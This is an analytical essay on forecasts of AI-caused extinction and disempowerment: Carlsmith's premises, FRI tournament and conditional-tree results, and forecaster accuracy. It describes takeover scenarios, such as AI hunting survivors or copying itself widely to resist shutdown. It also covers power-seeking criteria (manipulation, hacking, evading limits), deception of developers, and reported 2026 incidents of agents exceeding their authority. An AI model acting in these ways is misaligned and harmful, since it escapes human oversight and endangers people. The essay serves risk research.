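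- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but doesn't disempower them if they consent and benefit.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Carlsmith's fifth premise, that nearly all humans permanently lose power, is closest to disenfranchisement. Disenfranchised people might still be healthy, rich and free to run their daily lives, like residents of a well-governed country who can't vote. A forecaster who imagines that world could reasonably deny that it is a catastrophe, but probably wouldn't deny it if they imagined incapacitation instead.

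Thorstad lists several reasons a philosopher might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Some philosophers think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. Others fear that our descendants would suffer, or think that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. Someone who accepts one of these views could give the sixth premise a low probability and still expect AI to kill everyone.

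Another reason for a low answer is the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to have good values. Carlsmith doubts that a system would adopt good values just because they are right. If developers train an AI to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to fight poverty. He is less sure about whether intelligent agents would learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this if AI were much more powerful than people and had little to gain from them.

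The chess example shows that a highly intelligent system can have a strange goal, but not how often this would happen in practice. Carlsmith accepts that there could be strong tendencies towards some goals. Still, a forecaster would need to be quite confident in such a tendency to go from 95% to 40%.

### What the 40% measures

Some of the disagreement may come from how people define humanity's potential. If it means the best future still possible, a takeover might destroy little of it, because the AI could build a wonderful world, however unlikely that was. If it means the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability, a takeover could destroy most of it, but merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could also count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves this unresolved and invites readers to use their own definition, so two people could expect the same events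 and give very different answers.

Forecasters could also disagree only about ethics, and no later event could show who was right. Suppose two forecasters both think the AI systems in charge would be equally likely to have rich, happy lives or to feel nothing. If one values happy AI lives as much as human ones, they might put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, while the other would put it at 100% if they think any future that people did not choose is a catastrophe.

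This supports Carlsmith's view that the premise is largely a matter of ethics. But part of it is an ordinary prediction about whether AI rulers would feed people, imprison them or ignore them, although nobody has a track record of forecasting anything similar.

Some superforecasters may have given the sixth premise a low probability simply because they doubted that a takeover would happen, a doubt they had already counted under the fifth premise. In the individual answers from 2022, eight superforecasters gave the sixth premise 20% or less. Four of them had put disempowerment at 0.5% or lower, so they had to imagine a world they had almost ruled out. All eleven who gave the sixth premise 75% or more had put disempowerment at 1% or higher.

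The sixth premise made little difference to the typical forecast in that round. Multiplying each person's first five answers gives a median of about 0.18%, and including the sixth lowers it to 0.14%. A few individual forecasts changed more. Including the sixth answer lowers AI Expert #9's total from 4.1% to 0.4% and AI Expert #7's from 4% to 0.8%.

### Why fewer than 5,000 survivors is a demanding threshold

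The tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors is about one in 1.6 million of the world's population. If three disasters in a row each killed 99% of the people still alive, about 8,000 would remain, still too many to count as extinction. The survivors of the first disaster would tend to be the best protected or most isolated people, so the second would probably kill a smaller share.

Astral Codex Ten notes that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the initial blasts of a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities. One tournament team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. It also estimated that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, enough to keep the population above the extinction threshold even if everyone else died.

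Gradual population decline would also be too slow to wipe out humanity by 2100. If AI rulers prevented all births after 2040 but otherwise left people alone, hundreds of millions of people over 60 could still be alive then. To cause extinction by 2100, AI would have to kill people on an enormous scale or make the planet uninhabitable.

Some forecasters doubted that AI would have any reason to drive humanity extinct. One team argued that an AI at war with humanity would fight only the people who could threaten it, and would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Another team asked why an AI would fight over the Earth's resources when there are far more in space.

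### Why AI might kill the survivors anyway

An AI could kill people without hating them. Carlsmith writes that destroying people could be useful to an AI if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. Even a small group of survivors might seem dangerous if it could rebuild an industrial society and create a rival AI. Searching every island and forest would exhaust a human army's resources, but might take little effort for an AI with millions of drones.

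Survivors could also die without the AI hunting them down. One tournament team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, and another imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. These particular examples are fanciful, but changes to the air or climate would reach remote villages as well as cities. This answers the raccoon argument better than a deliberate hunt does, because it doesn't depend on the AI having any interest in the villagers. But the AI would need industrial power on a planetary scale, early enough for people to die before the deadline.

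### Why AI might leave people alive

Astral Codex Ten suggests three ways AI might kill a large part of humanity without causing extinction. People might fight a war against AI and win. An AI without ambitions of its own might help terrorists make a biological weapon and then do nothing to finish off the survivors. Or AI might defeat humanity but let people go on living in some form.

An AI that won might spare people for several reasons. It might find them useful, as one tournament team suggested. Carlsmith adds that developers might remove an AI's willingness to harm people directly but fail to stop it from seeking power in other ways. People and AI might also compromise. If an AI had made so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet, both sides might prefer to share power.

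Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because an AI with long-term goals that had already seized some power would still have reasons to want more. Bales points out that many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives. If AI systems that didn't care made those decisions instead, humanity would lose that protection, even if nobody had tried to kill it.

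Extinction could come long after a takeover, and after the deadline of any existing forecast. So a forecaster might think that losing control to AI would eventually cause human extinction and still give it a low probability by 2100.

### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

Three panels of forecasters estimated how bad the consequences would be if AGI arrived by 2070. This assumption removes most of the disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming, but the panels forecast different outcomes by different dates.

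| Forecasters | Outcome | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction | 2200 | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts | Human extinction | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament AI experts | Human extinction | 2200 | 7% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI | 2200 | 6% |
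| Samotsvety, all eleven members | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI | None | 38% |
| Samotsvety, the five members not already highly engaged in effective altruism | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI | None | 23% |

The highest forecast (38%) is 38 times the lowest (1%), but much of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The tournament superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6%, twice as high, for a broader outcome by 2200. If the broader outcome explains that doubling, differences in the questions account for a factor of six. The remaining gap, between 6% and 38%, is also about sixfold.

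On this estimate, the questions account for about half of the disagreement, measured in ratios, since 6 × 6.3 ≈ 38. For the five Samotsvety members, the questions account for more than half, since the total gap is 23-fold and the remaining gap is a little under fourfold.

Some of the remaining gap may also come from Samotsvety's broader question, which had no deadline and included people misusing AI. But the team's takeover forecasts, which exclude misuse and everything after 2100, still imply a risk of about 31% once transformative AI arrives, or 16% for the five members, compared with Good Judgment's 6%.

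Good Judgment's forecast covered another hundred years, so a longer period can't explain the difference. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to be a real disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be. But the comparison assumes that Samotsvety's members thought nearly every takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Lifland did, giving Carlsmith's sixth premise 95%, but the other members' views on this are not public.

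The doubling from 3% to 6% is the least certain step in the calculation. Different groups of superforecasters answered the two questions, and their probabilities of AGI arriving by 2070 had already differed threefold. Good Judgment's question was also narrower in one way, because it covered only disasters caused by losing control of AGI. If some people took the tournament survey's ambiguous question to cover extinction from any cause, their forecasts for AI alone would have been lower than the table shows.

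### What still can't be compared

The three panels probably imagined different worlds when they assumed AGI by 2070. The tournament's superforecasters had given it only a 13% chance, so they had to picture surprisingly fast progress. Good Judgment's superforecasters had given it 40% and had less to revise. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 may imagine AGI in 2065 coming from a sudden breakthrough that nobody had prepared for, which could raise their conditional forecast. Or they may not really imagine it, and give nearly the same answer as before.

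The outcomes also can't be ranked on a single scale of severity. Permanent disempowerment may be an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Extinction might not be one, because Toby Ord, whose definition Carlsmith follows, counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of "humanity". If AI replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, that would be extinction under the tournament's definition but might not be an existential catastrophe under Ord's. The probability of existential catastrophe could therefore be lower than the probability of extinction.

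Open Philanthropy, which paid for Good Judgment's forecasts, avoided part of this problem by asking about extinction as well as lost potential. But forecasters still had to decide how much lost potential would count, and their single figure of 6% doesn't separate the risk of extinction from the risk of outcomes that people would survive.

For the same reason, the 6% from Good Judgment's superforecasters and the 7% from the tournament's AI experts don't show that the two groups agree about AGI. The experts were asked only about extinction, and their figure would probably have been higher if it had also included permanent disempowerment.

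## Conditional trees: which events would change forecasters' minds

When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their forecast of extinction rose more than fourfold. Many other events could change a forecast, and some could happen within a few years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on an FRI study that looked for the most informative of these events. The outcome was always AI-caused extinction by 2100, defined as in the tournament.

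### From interviews to forecasting questions

A conditional tree starts with a person's current forecast and branches according to whether certain events happen. Each branch ends in a revised forecast. The events don't have to cause the outcome being forecast. For example, an official inquiry into a dangerous AI system could raise someone's forecast of extinction because of what it uncovered.

FRI worked in four steps between May 2022 and October 2023:

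1. Researchers interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts and three were superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees usually named an event by 2030 that would greatly raise their forecast, then did the same for two later dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, and FRI offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.
2. FRI staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with precise criteria.
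3. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. FRI used their answers, and rankings by five people who knew the concerned experts' views well, to choose 11 questions. It added two popular ones from Metaculus.
4. The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random three or six of them.

The superforecasters later rated ten more questions, two from the interviews and eight from forecasting sites.

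The average forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.25% among the eight superforecasters and 16.8% among the eleven experts. All eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and FRI recruited the experts from its list of candidates. Every superforecaster was therefore sceptical and every expert was concerned, so the results can't separate the effects of forecasting skill, expertise and prior opinion.

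### How much an answer is worth

Relative risk is the forecast if an event happens, divided by the current forecast. It shows how much the event would change the forecast, but not how likely the event is. Value of information (VOI) combines the two.

It uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a probability *p*, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, about 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and zero when the outcome is certain. If U is extinction and C is the event, the value of learning whether C happens is

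VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

That is the forecaster's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. McCaslin and colleagues write the formula using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but the result is the same.

Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty to reduce, so even a very informative question gets a low VOI. To compare forecasters fairly, FRI divides each person's VOI by its maximum possible value, H(P(U)). A score of 100% means the answer would settle whether extinction happens, and a score of 0% means it would not change the person's forecast.

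The respondents gave only P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The forecast if the event doesn't happen follows from those three:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)].

The probability that U happens without C can't be negative, so P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U). Many forecasters broke this rule at first. The survey checked for the mistake and asked them to revise their answers.

### One superforecaster's answers

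The highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would restrict the rights of many people in some country. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and this event a 0.5% chance, but put extinction at 10% if the event happened. The chance of both is 0.005 × 0.10, or 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total extinction risk. If the event doesn't happen, the extinction forecast falls to about 0.05%.

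This person's uncertainty starts at 0.0114 bits. The expected uncertainty after learning the answer is

0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.00623 ≈ 0.0085 bits.

The answer therefore removes about 25% of the uncertainty rather than half, because a forecaster who learned the event had happened would still be unsure whether extinction would follow.

The other seven superforecasters thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but its occurrence would hardly have changed their forecasts. Three would not have changed them at all, and one would have lowered theirs. The group's average relative risk is about 13 because one person's forecast would have risen a hundredfold, while the other seven had relative risks close to 1. Without that person, the question's average score would drop from 3.55% of the maximum to about 0.5%.

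The average relative risk also can't be combined with the group's average probability of 16%. A forecaster who gives an event a 16% chance can't consistently say that it would multiply the risk of catastrophe by more than 6.25 (1 ÷ 0.16), because the probability of both the event and a catastrophe happening would then exceed the total probability of a catastrophe.

The criteria may explain why the event did not alarm most of the group. The event would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems stopped 5% of adults in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or cut more than 10% of a country's people off from parts of the internet for three months. The criteria don't require the AI to act against its owners' wishes, so a repressive government that used AI to run its blacklists could meet some of them. The interviewee who suggested the event had also imagined an inadequate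 response to the harm, but the question writers left that out.

### What would move each group

The table shows average answers for eight of the questions. "Score" is the share of the maximum VOI.

| Event | Superforecasters: probability | Relative risk | Score | Experts: probability | Relative risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people's rights by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
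| A leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| By 2030, experts consider cheap extinction-level pathogens feasible | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI outscores graduate students in a broad exam by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
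| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response fails | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

The experts' relative risks look small partly because their initial forecasts were high. A forecast of 16.8% can't rise more than about sixfold, since a probability can't exceed 100%. A relative risk of 1.9 would raise it to about 32%, an increase of 15 percentage points. For a superforecaster at 0.25%, a relative risk of 13.4 would add only about three points.

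The superforecasters gave their highest scores to questions about harm that had already happened. Their top question required that AI kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and that an expert panel find within two years that the world's response had cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. This comes close to testing their main reason for doubting that AI could disempower humanity, which is their belief that people would react effectively to early damage. But one person's strong opinion raised this question's average score too.

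Advances in AI ability mattered much less to them. They gave a better than even chance that by 2040 an AI would outscore at least two of three science and mathematics graduate students in a broad exam set by experts, but on average this would not change their forecast of extinction. This supports the evidence from other studies that doubt that powerful AI will arrive is not the main reason for their low forecasts, though passing an exam is much easier than doing all human work.

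The experts cared more about alignment. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named warning signs related to it, and ten named concrete harms. For the experts who rated the questions, the most informative one was whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070. To count, a system would have to do well on tests of knowledge and programming, pass the best alignment tests, and convince leading safety researchers that it was aligned and not just pretending to be.

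The two groups probably had different scenarios in mind when they answered that question. "No aligned AGI" would be true if all AGI was misaligned or if nobody had built AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters lowered their forecasts because they were thinking of the second case. If so, the gap between 0.37% and 14.71% partly reflects beliefs about when AGI will arrive. A question that assumed AGI existed and asked only whether it was aligned would give a cleaner comparison.

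The split between harm and alignment has exceptions. Both groups ranked the question about restricting rights first among the 2030 questions and the question about power-seeking in the top half overall. The superforecasters also gave the question about pathogens a fairly high score, though it asks what experts believe is feasible, not whether anyone has come to harm.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar division. Alignment research mattered more to the concerned group, while lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking mattered more to the sceptics. The similarity isn't independent confirmation, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both projects.

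### How reliable the rankings are

After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

Individual answers also changed a lot. For the 2030 questions, the scores from the superforecasters' one-minute answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with those from their longer answers two months later. One person's answer of 25% put the question about rights at the top, but that person had answered 1.8% the first time. Every superforecaster whose first answers were available had scored a question about rising revenue from deep learning at zero, but it came second for 2030 in the longer survey. More careful thought could explain some of these changes, but they also suggest that many people don't have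 stable answers.

Scores for the later questions were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.99. A few extreme answers may account for much of the high correlation, because the correlations for the lower-scoring questions were only 0.1 to 0.4.

The first filter worked poorly for the experts. To check it, FRI randomly chose one 2030 question to keep from those that both the superforecasters and the experts' stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half. The real experts ranked this question, about AI buying goods without human involvement, second among the 2030 questions. FRI may therefore have discarded other questions that the experts would have found useful.

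Two broader findings have better statistical support. The experts expected to learn much more from the questions about 2040 to 2070 (average score 5.9%) than from those about 2030 (0.63%; p = 0.043). If that is right, even clear answers by 2030 would leave most of their uncertainty unresolved. The superforecasters' scores were about the same for both periods.

The interviews also produced more informative questions than the forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high with the superforecasters as popular questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold (p = 0.025). The questions of whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI could make a full-length film both scored 0.00%. Forecasting sites don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction, so this mainly shows that the most popular AI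 questions are poor guides to the risk.

### If several warnings came true

The relative risks for separate events can't simply be multiplied. Four of the superforecasters' highest-scoring questions were about dangerous pathogens, AI restricting rights, a power-seeking AI, and a million deaths with a failed response. Multiplying their average relative risks gives about 1,400, which would take a forecast of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. In two of the averages, a single respondent inflates the figure. The events also overlap, since someone who knew that AI had killed a million people would learn less from hearing that developers had tried to disable a power-seeking system.

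FRI therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of the four events happening or not happening. Seven of them estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%, and the spreadsheet showed each person the overall extinction forecast their answers implied. Because the combinations cover every possibility, this format can't leave out a route to disaster the way a single chain can.

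| What happens | Superforecasters' forecast of extinction |
|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.94% |
| None of the four events | about 0.3% |
| At least the pathogen event and the million deaths | 6.21% |
| All four events | about 10% |

If all four events happened, the superforecasters' forecast of AI catastrophe would be 10.7 times as high. It would still be below the experts' starting forecast of 16.8%, and the experts would presumably have raised theirs too. The two groups would be closer but would probably still disagree.

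The starting figure of 0.94% is almost four times the 0.25% from the main survey. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change their forecasts. The 4.2% forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the average of the seven. News about AI or the exercise itself may have caused the two increases. If the exercise did, this is the opposite of what critics of multi-stage forecasts expect, which is that working through scenarios lowers forecasts.

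There is also a mathematical reason to expect few sceptics to change their minds. Someone at 0.25% would be inconsistent to give more than about a 1.5% chance (0.25 ÷ 16.8) of ever seeing evidence that would raise their forecast to 16.8%, because their forecast should then already be higher. A consistent expert at 16.8%, by contrast, could think there was up to an 83% chance of eventually coming down to 0.25%, for example after decades in which powerful AI proved safe.

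Forecasters could also compare whole models instead of lists of events. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests keeping the structure of another person's model, filling in one's own probabilities, and looking at the resulting forecast. A superforecaster who did this with an expert's tree would learn whether the two disagreed about the probabilities or about which events belong in the tree.

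### Whether the warning events have happened

AI hasn't killed a million people, and the question about restricting rights stays open until 2030. The questions about power-seeking and deception are harder to judge because AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026.

The power-seeking question has two parts. First, an AI that cost at least $5 million to develop must do at least one of the following on its own:

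- acquire a large amount of computing power
- open or take over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- try to manipulate people into acting for it
- break into the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquire, take over or interfere with weapons
- spread itself, or get around attempts to limit what it does
- engage in hacking

Second, its developers must then try to disable or destroy it, voluntarily or because a regulator makes them.

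The 2026 incidents appear to meet the first part, because an agent that attacks another organisation's computers is hacking, and the criteria don't exclude tests or set a minimum level of damage. It is more doubtful that they meet the second part. Some developers paused work or delayed a release, but that isn't clearly an attempt to disable the system. Stopping a group of agents might count if "AI system" means those running copies, but not if it means the underlying model, which the developer may go on using.

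The deception question needs any one of three things by 2030:

- An AI from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company inquiry reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or the people using it. Concealment counts.
- Such an AI causes at least $10,000 of damage, and an expert panel concludes that it hid its plans.
- A top laboratory publicly reports deceptive behaviour, or something equivalent, by one of its most advanced systems.

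An agent can exceed its authority without deceiving anyone, so the incidents would count under the first condition only if an inquiry found deception or concealment. But the third condition doesn't require damage or a deployed product, so a laboratory's own safety report could satisfy it by describing deliberate deception in an artificial test. Because that standard is so low, the experts' 66% looks more reasonable than the superforecasters' 32%.

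FRI posted the power-seeking question on two public forecasting sites. Manifold's version, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, stood at 66% in May 2025. The question was still unresolved in May 2026, before that summer's disclosures. FRI did not post the deception question, so neither site has to rule on it. It is unclear whether anyone has officially judged either question since the disclosures.

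The public forecasts add little, because few people have made them. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a question about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, the forecast was 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they didn't. It was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years and 5% if it didn't. The first pair puts the overall risk between 13% and 45%, and the second puts it between 5% and 13%. Both pairs can be right only if the risk is exactly 13%, which would mean that developers were certain not to shut down a power-seeking AI.

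If a judge decided that both warning events had occurred, the forecasters might not react as they had predicted, because they may have been imagining more alarming events than ones that barely meet the criteria. Under their predictions, a superforecaster at 0.25% with the group's average relative risks would move to 0.8% after the deception event alone, or 0.6% after the power-seeking event alone. An expert at 16.8% would move to about 18% after the deception event or 24% after the power-seeking event. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once the questions start to resolve in 2030, which would show whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

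## How the forecasters have done on questions already resolved

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved, so it is now possible to check whether the people who disagree about extinction also differ in accuracy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (presumably counting each deadline separately). Those 38 covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

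### Accuracy by group

Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

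However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone could therefore score well by expecting little change, without knowing much about the subject.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports FRI's practice of reporting medians. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A median also can't remove an error that most participants share, as they did on AI.

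### AI and climate technology

Participants forecast the best AI score on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

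| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because the same general improvement in AI models probably explains all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than 65 to 1 and may not be much stronger than the evidence from a single question.

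Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

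So these forecasters don't underestimate technological change in general. In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

FRI also checked whether participants who had forecast the resolved questions more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

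A real link could still exist, because luck strongly affects scores from 38 questions. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2. The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test.

People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives this as one of three reasons to prefer the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. The second is that people who give high estimates show signs of being too pessimistic. The third is the limited evidence on track records, including a comparison in which superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the range of effects development projects would have. The author concedes that this task is very different from forecasting biological catastrophes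 over a century.

The 2025 scores weaken the third reason, since the experts did just as well overall and better on AI. They also cast some doubt on the first reason, because low estimates were associated with skill at predicting people but not with skill at predicting events.

Some forecasters with excellent records are more worried than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all had higher estimates of AI risk and had done well in a 2023 forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that their own high estimate may have made them more likely to notice the pattern.

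### Forecasts from the expert panel

FRI's newer panel, LEAP, has made the same kind of mistake about AI. In late 2025 it forecast the best score by any AI on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. FRI concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

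A commenter pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. An AI with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, so luck is a possible but weak explanation. Both the experts and the superforecasters also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

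The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons also look too low. By May 2026 the best result had almost reached the experts' and superforecasters' medians for the end of the year. Those medians will be about right only if the best result rises by no more than 10% to 13% in the remaining months.

Some panellists have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' most common answer rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later. But 74% of all participants changed their forecasts by no more than one point on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

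### From AI progress to AI risk

These errors are a reason to raise low forecasts of risk, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

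How much an expert should raise their overall forecast depends on how likely they previously thought rapid progress was. An expert who accepts the 2% and 10% figures, considers only those two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall forecast of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the benchmark results persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, their forecast rises to 6.8%, which is less than double.

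It is hard to tell from the panel's answers how likely its members thought rapid progress was. The question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported such answers as probabilities but changed the wording after critics objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

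The mistakes might also come from a habit of thought that affects every stage of the forecast. The superforecasters tend to expect things to stay as they are, and they argue that an AI takeover is unlikely partly because nothing like it has ever happened. If this habit led them to misjudge AI's results on mathematics tests, it could also lead them to misjudge whether humans will keep control of AI. This is the best argument for discounting their low forecasts, but it assumes that the two errors have the same cause.

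There is some evidence against that assumption. The panel forecast whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters thus don't dismiss large accidents involving AI, but they doubt that such an accident would grow into a disaster for all of humanity.

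The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction a low probability even if AGI arrived by 2070, so their doubt about extinction doesn't depend much on how fast AI improves. A superforecaster could admit to being badly wrong about benchmarks and still keep nearly all of their reasons for thinking people would survive.

Forecasters may also underestimate how quickly governments will act. In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. An export control would also do little against an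 AI that has escaped its developer. But the suspension suggests that forecasters could underestimate the pace of change in government as well as in technology, and the two errors would bias their estimates of the risk in opposite directions.

No question about whether people could defeat hostile AI has resolved. The question about accidents is the nearest thing to a test in the next few years. Both groups gave even odds that such an accident, if one ever happens, will happen by 2035. The response to it would be informative whichever group turned out to be right.

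### The case against using these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those people, and that forecasters of AI extinction can't provide the justification. They don't object to the research, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability. They consider three ways to support a probability and reject all three.

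The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate the chance that anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

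A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is to use estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need, but even correct estimates wouldn't cover loss of control.

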